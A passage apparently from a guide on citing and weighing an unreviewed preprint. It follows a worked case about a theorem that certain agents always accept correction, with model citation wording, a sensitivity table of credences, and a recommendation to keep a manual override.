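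### Citing a result that nobody has reviewed

In her report for the employer, the computer scientist should name the version of the preprint and say who checked what. The wording depends on how much she relies on the preprint.

To mention the claim:

> In a preprint that no journal has reviewed (version 2, October 2026), the author claims that these agents always accept correction. We have not checked the proof.

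To build on it provisionally:

> Section 5 assumes the preprint's main theorem, which we have not verified. Sections 1 to 4 do not depend on it.

To rely on the theorem:

> A learning theorist worked through the proof for us, except for Lemma 4, which the author has proved in Lean. We worked out the simplest case ourselves. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot influence whether the operator corrects it, and we do not know whether this holds in our plant.

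If the theorist agrees, she should name him so readers can judge his expertise. She should not write that "two experts confirmed the proof", because the second expert read only the first one's notes. She also should not write that the paper "has been verified in Lean". She and Wang give every numbered result its own verdict, and when a proof depends on something the system has not proved, they call the result "verified conditionally" and list the conditions.

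Conditions are easy to lose when people cite a result. One paper She and Wang tested was about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples. The paper called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails for some cases the corollary covers. A correction was published seven years later. Anyone who had copied out the condition when citing the corollary would have had a better chance of noticing the error.

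### Are the numbers too precise?

The computer scientist's calculation may be useful even though she guessed most of the numbers and can't defend 0.9 against 0.88. A critic could object that multiplying guesses only makes them look scientific, but Ord and colleagues argue that even crude estimates can change how we see a risk. In their example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if both guesses were several times too high, the report's figure would still be far too low.

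She can test her guesses by changing them and seeing whether her decision changes. This table shows her final credence in the theorem for three base rates and three likelihood ratios for the first specialist's report.

| Base rate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Three of the nine results are below 0.83, so the decision to fund the extension depends on her guesses. Double counting could also reverse the decision. With a base rate of 0.6 and a ratio of 2, her credence is 0.82 and the employer should wait. If she also counted the second specialist as another ratio of 2, her credence would rise to 0.90 and the employer would go ahead.

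The decision about the override hardly depends on the table. If the theorem has a 0.9 probability of being true, she would have to raise the probability that its assumptions fit from 0.3 to 0.88 to justify leaving out the override, so she can recommend the override firmly. She should tell her employer that the theorem is probably true but that whether to fund the extension is a close call, and ask for $1,800 to have someone else read the proof.
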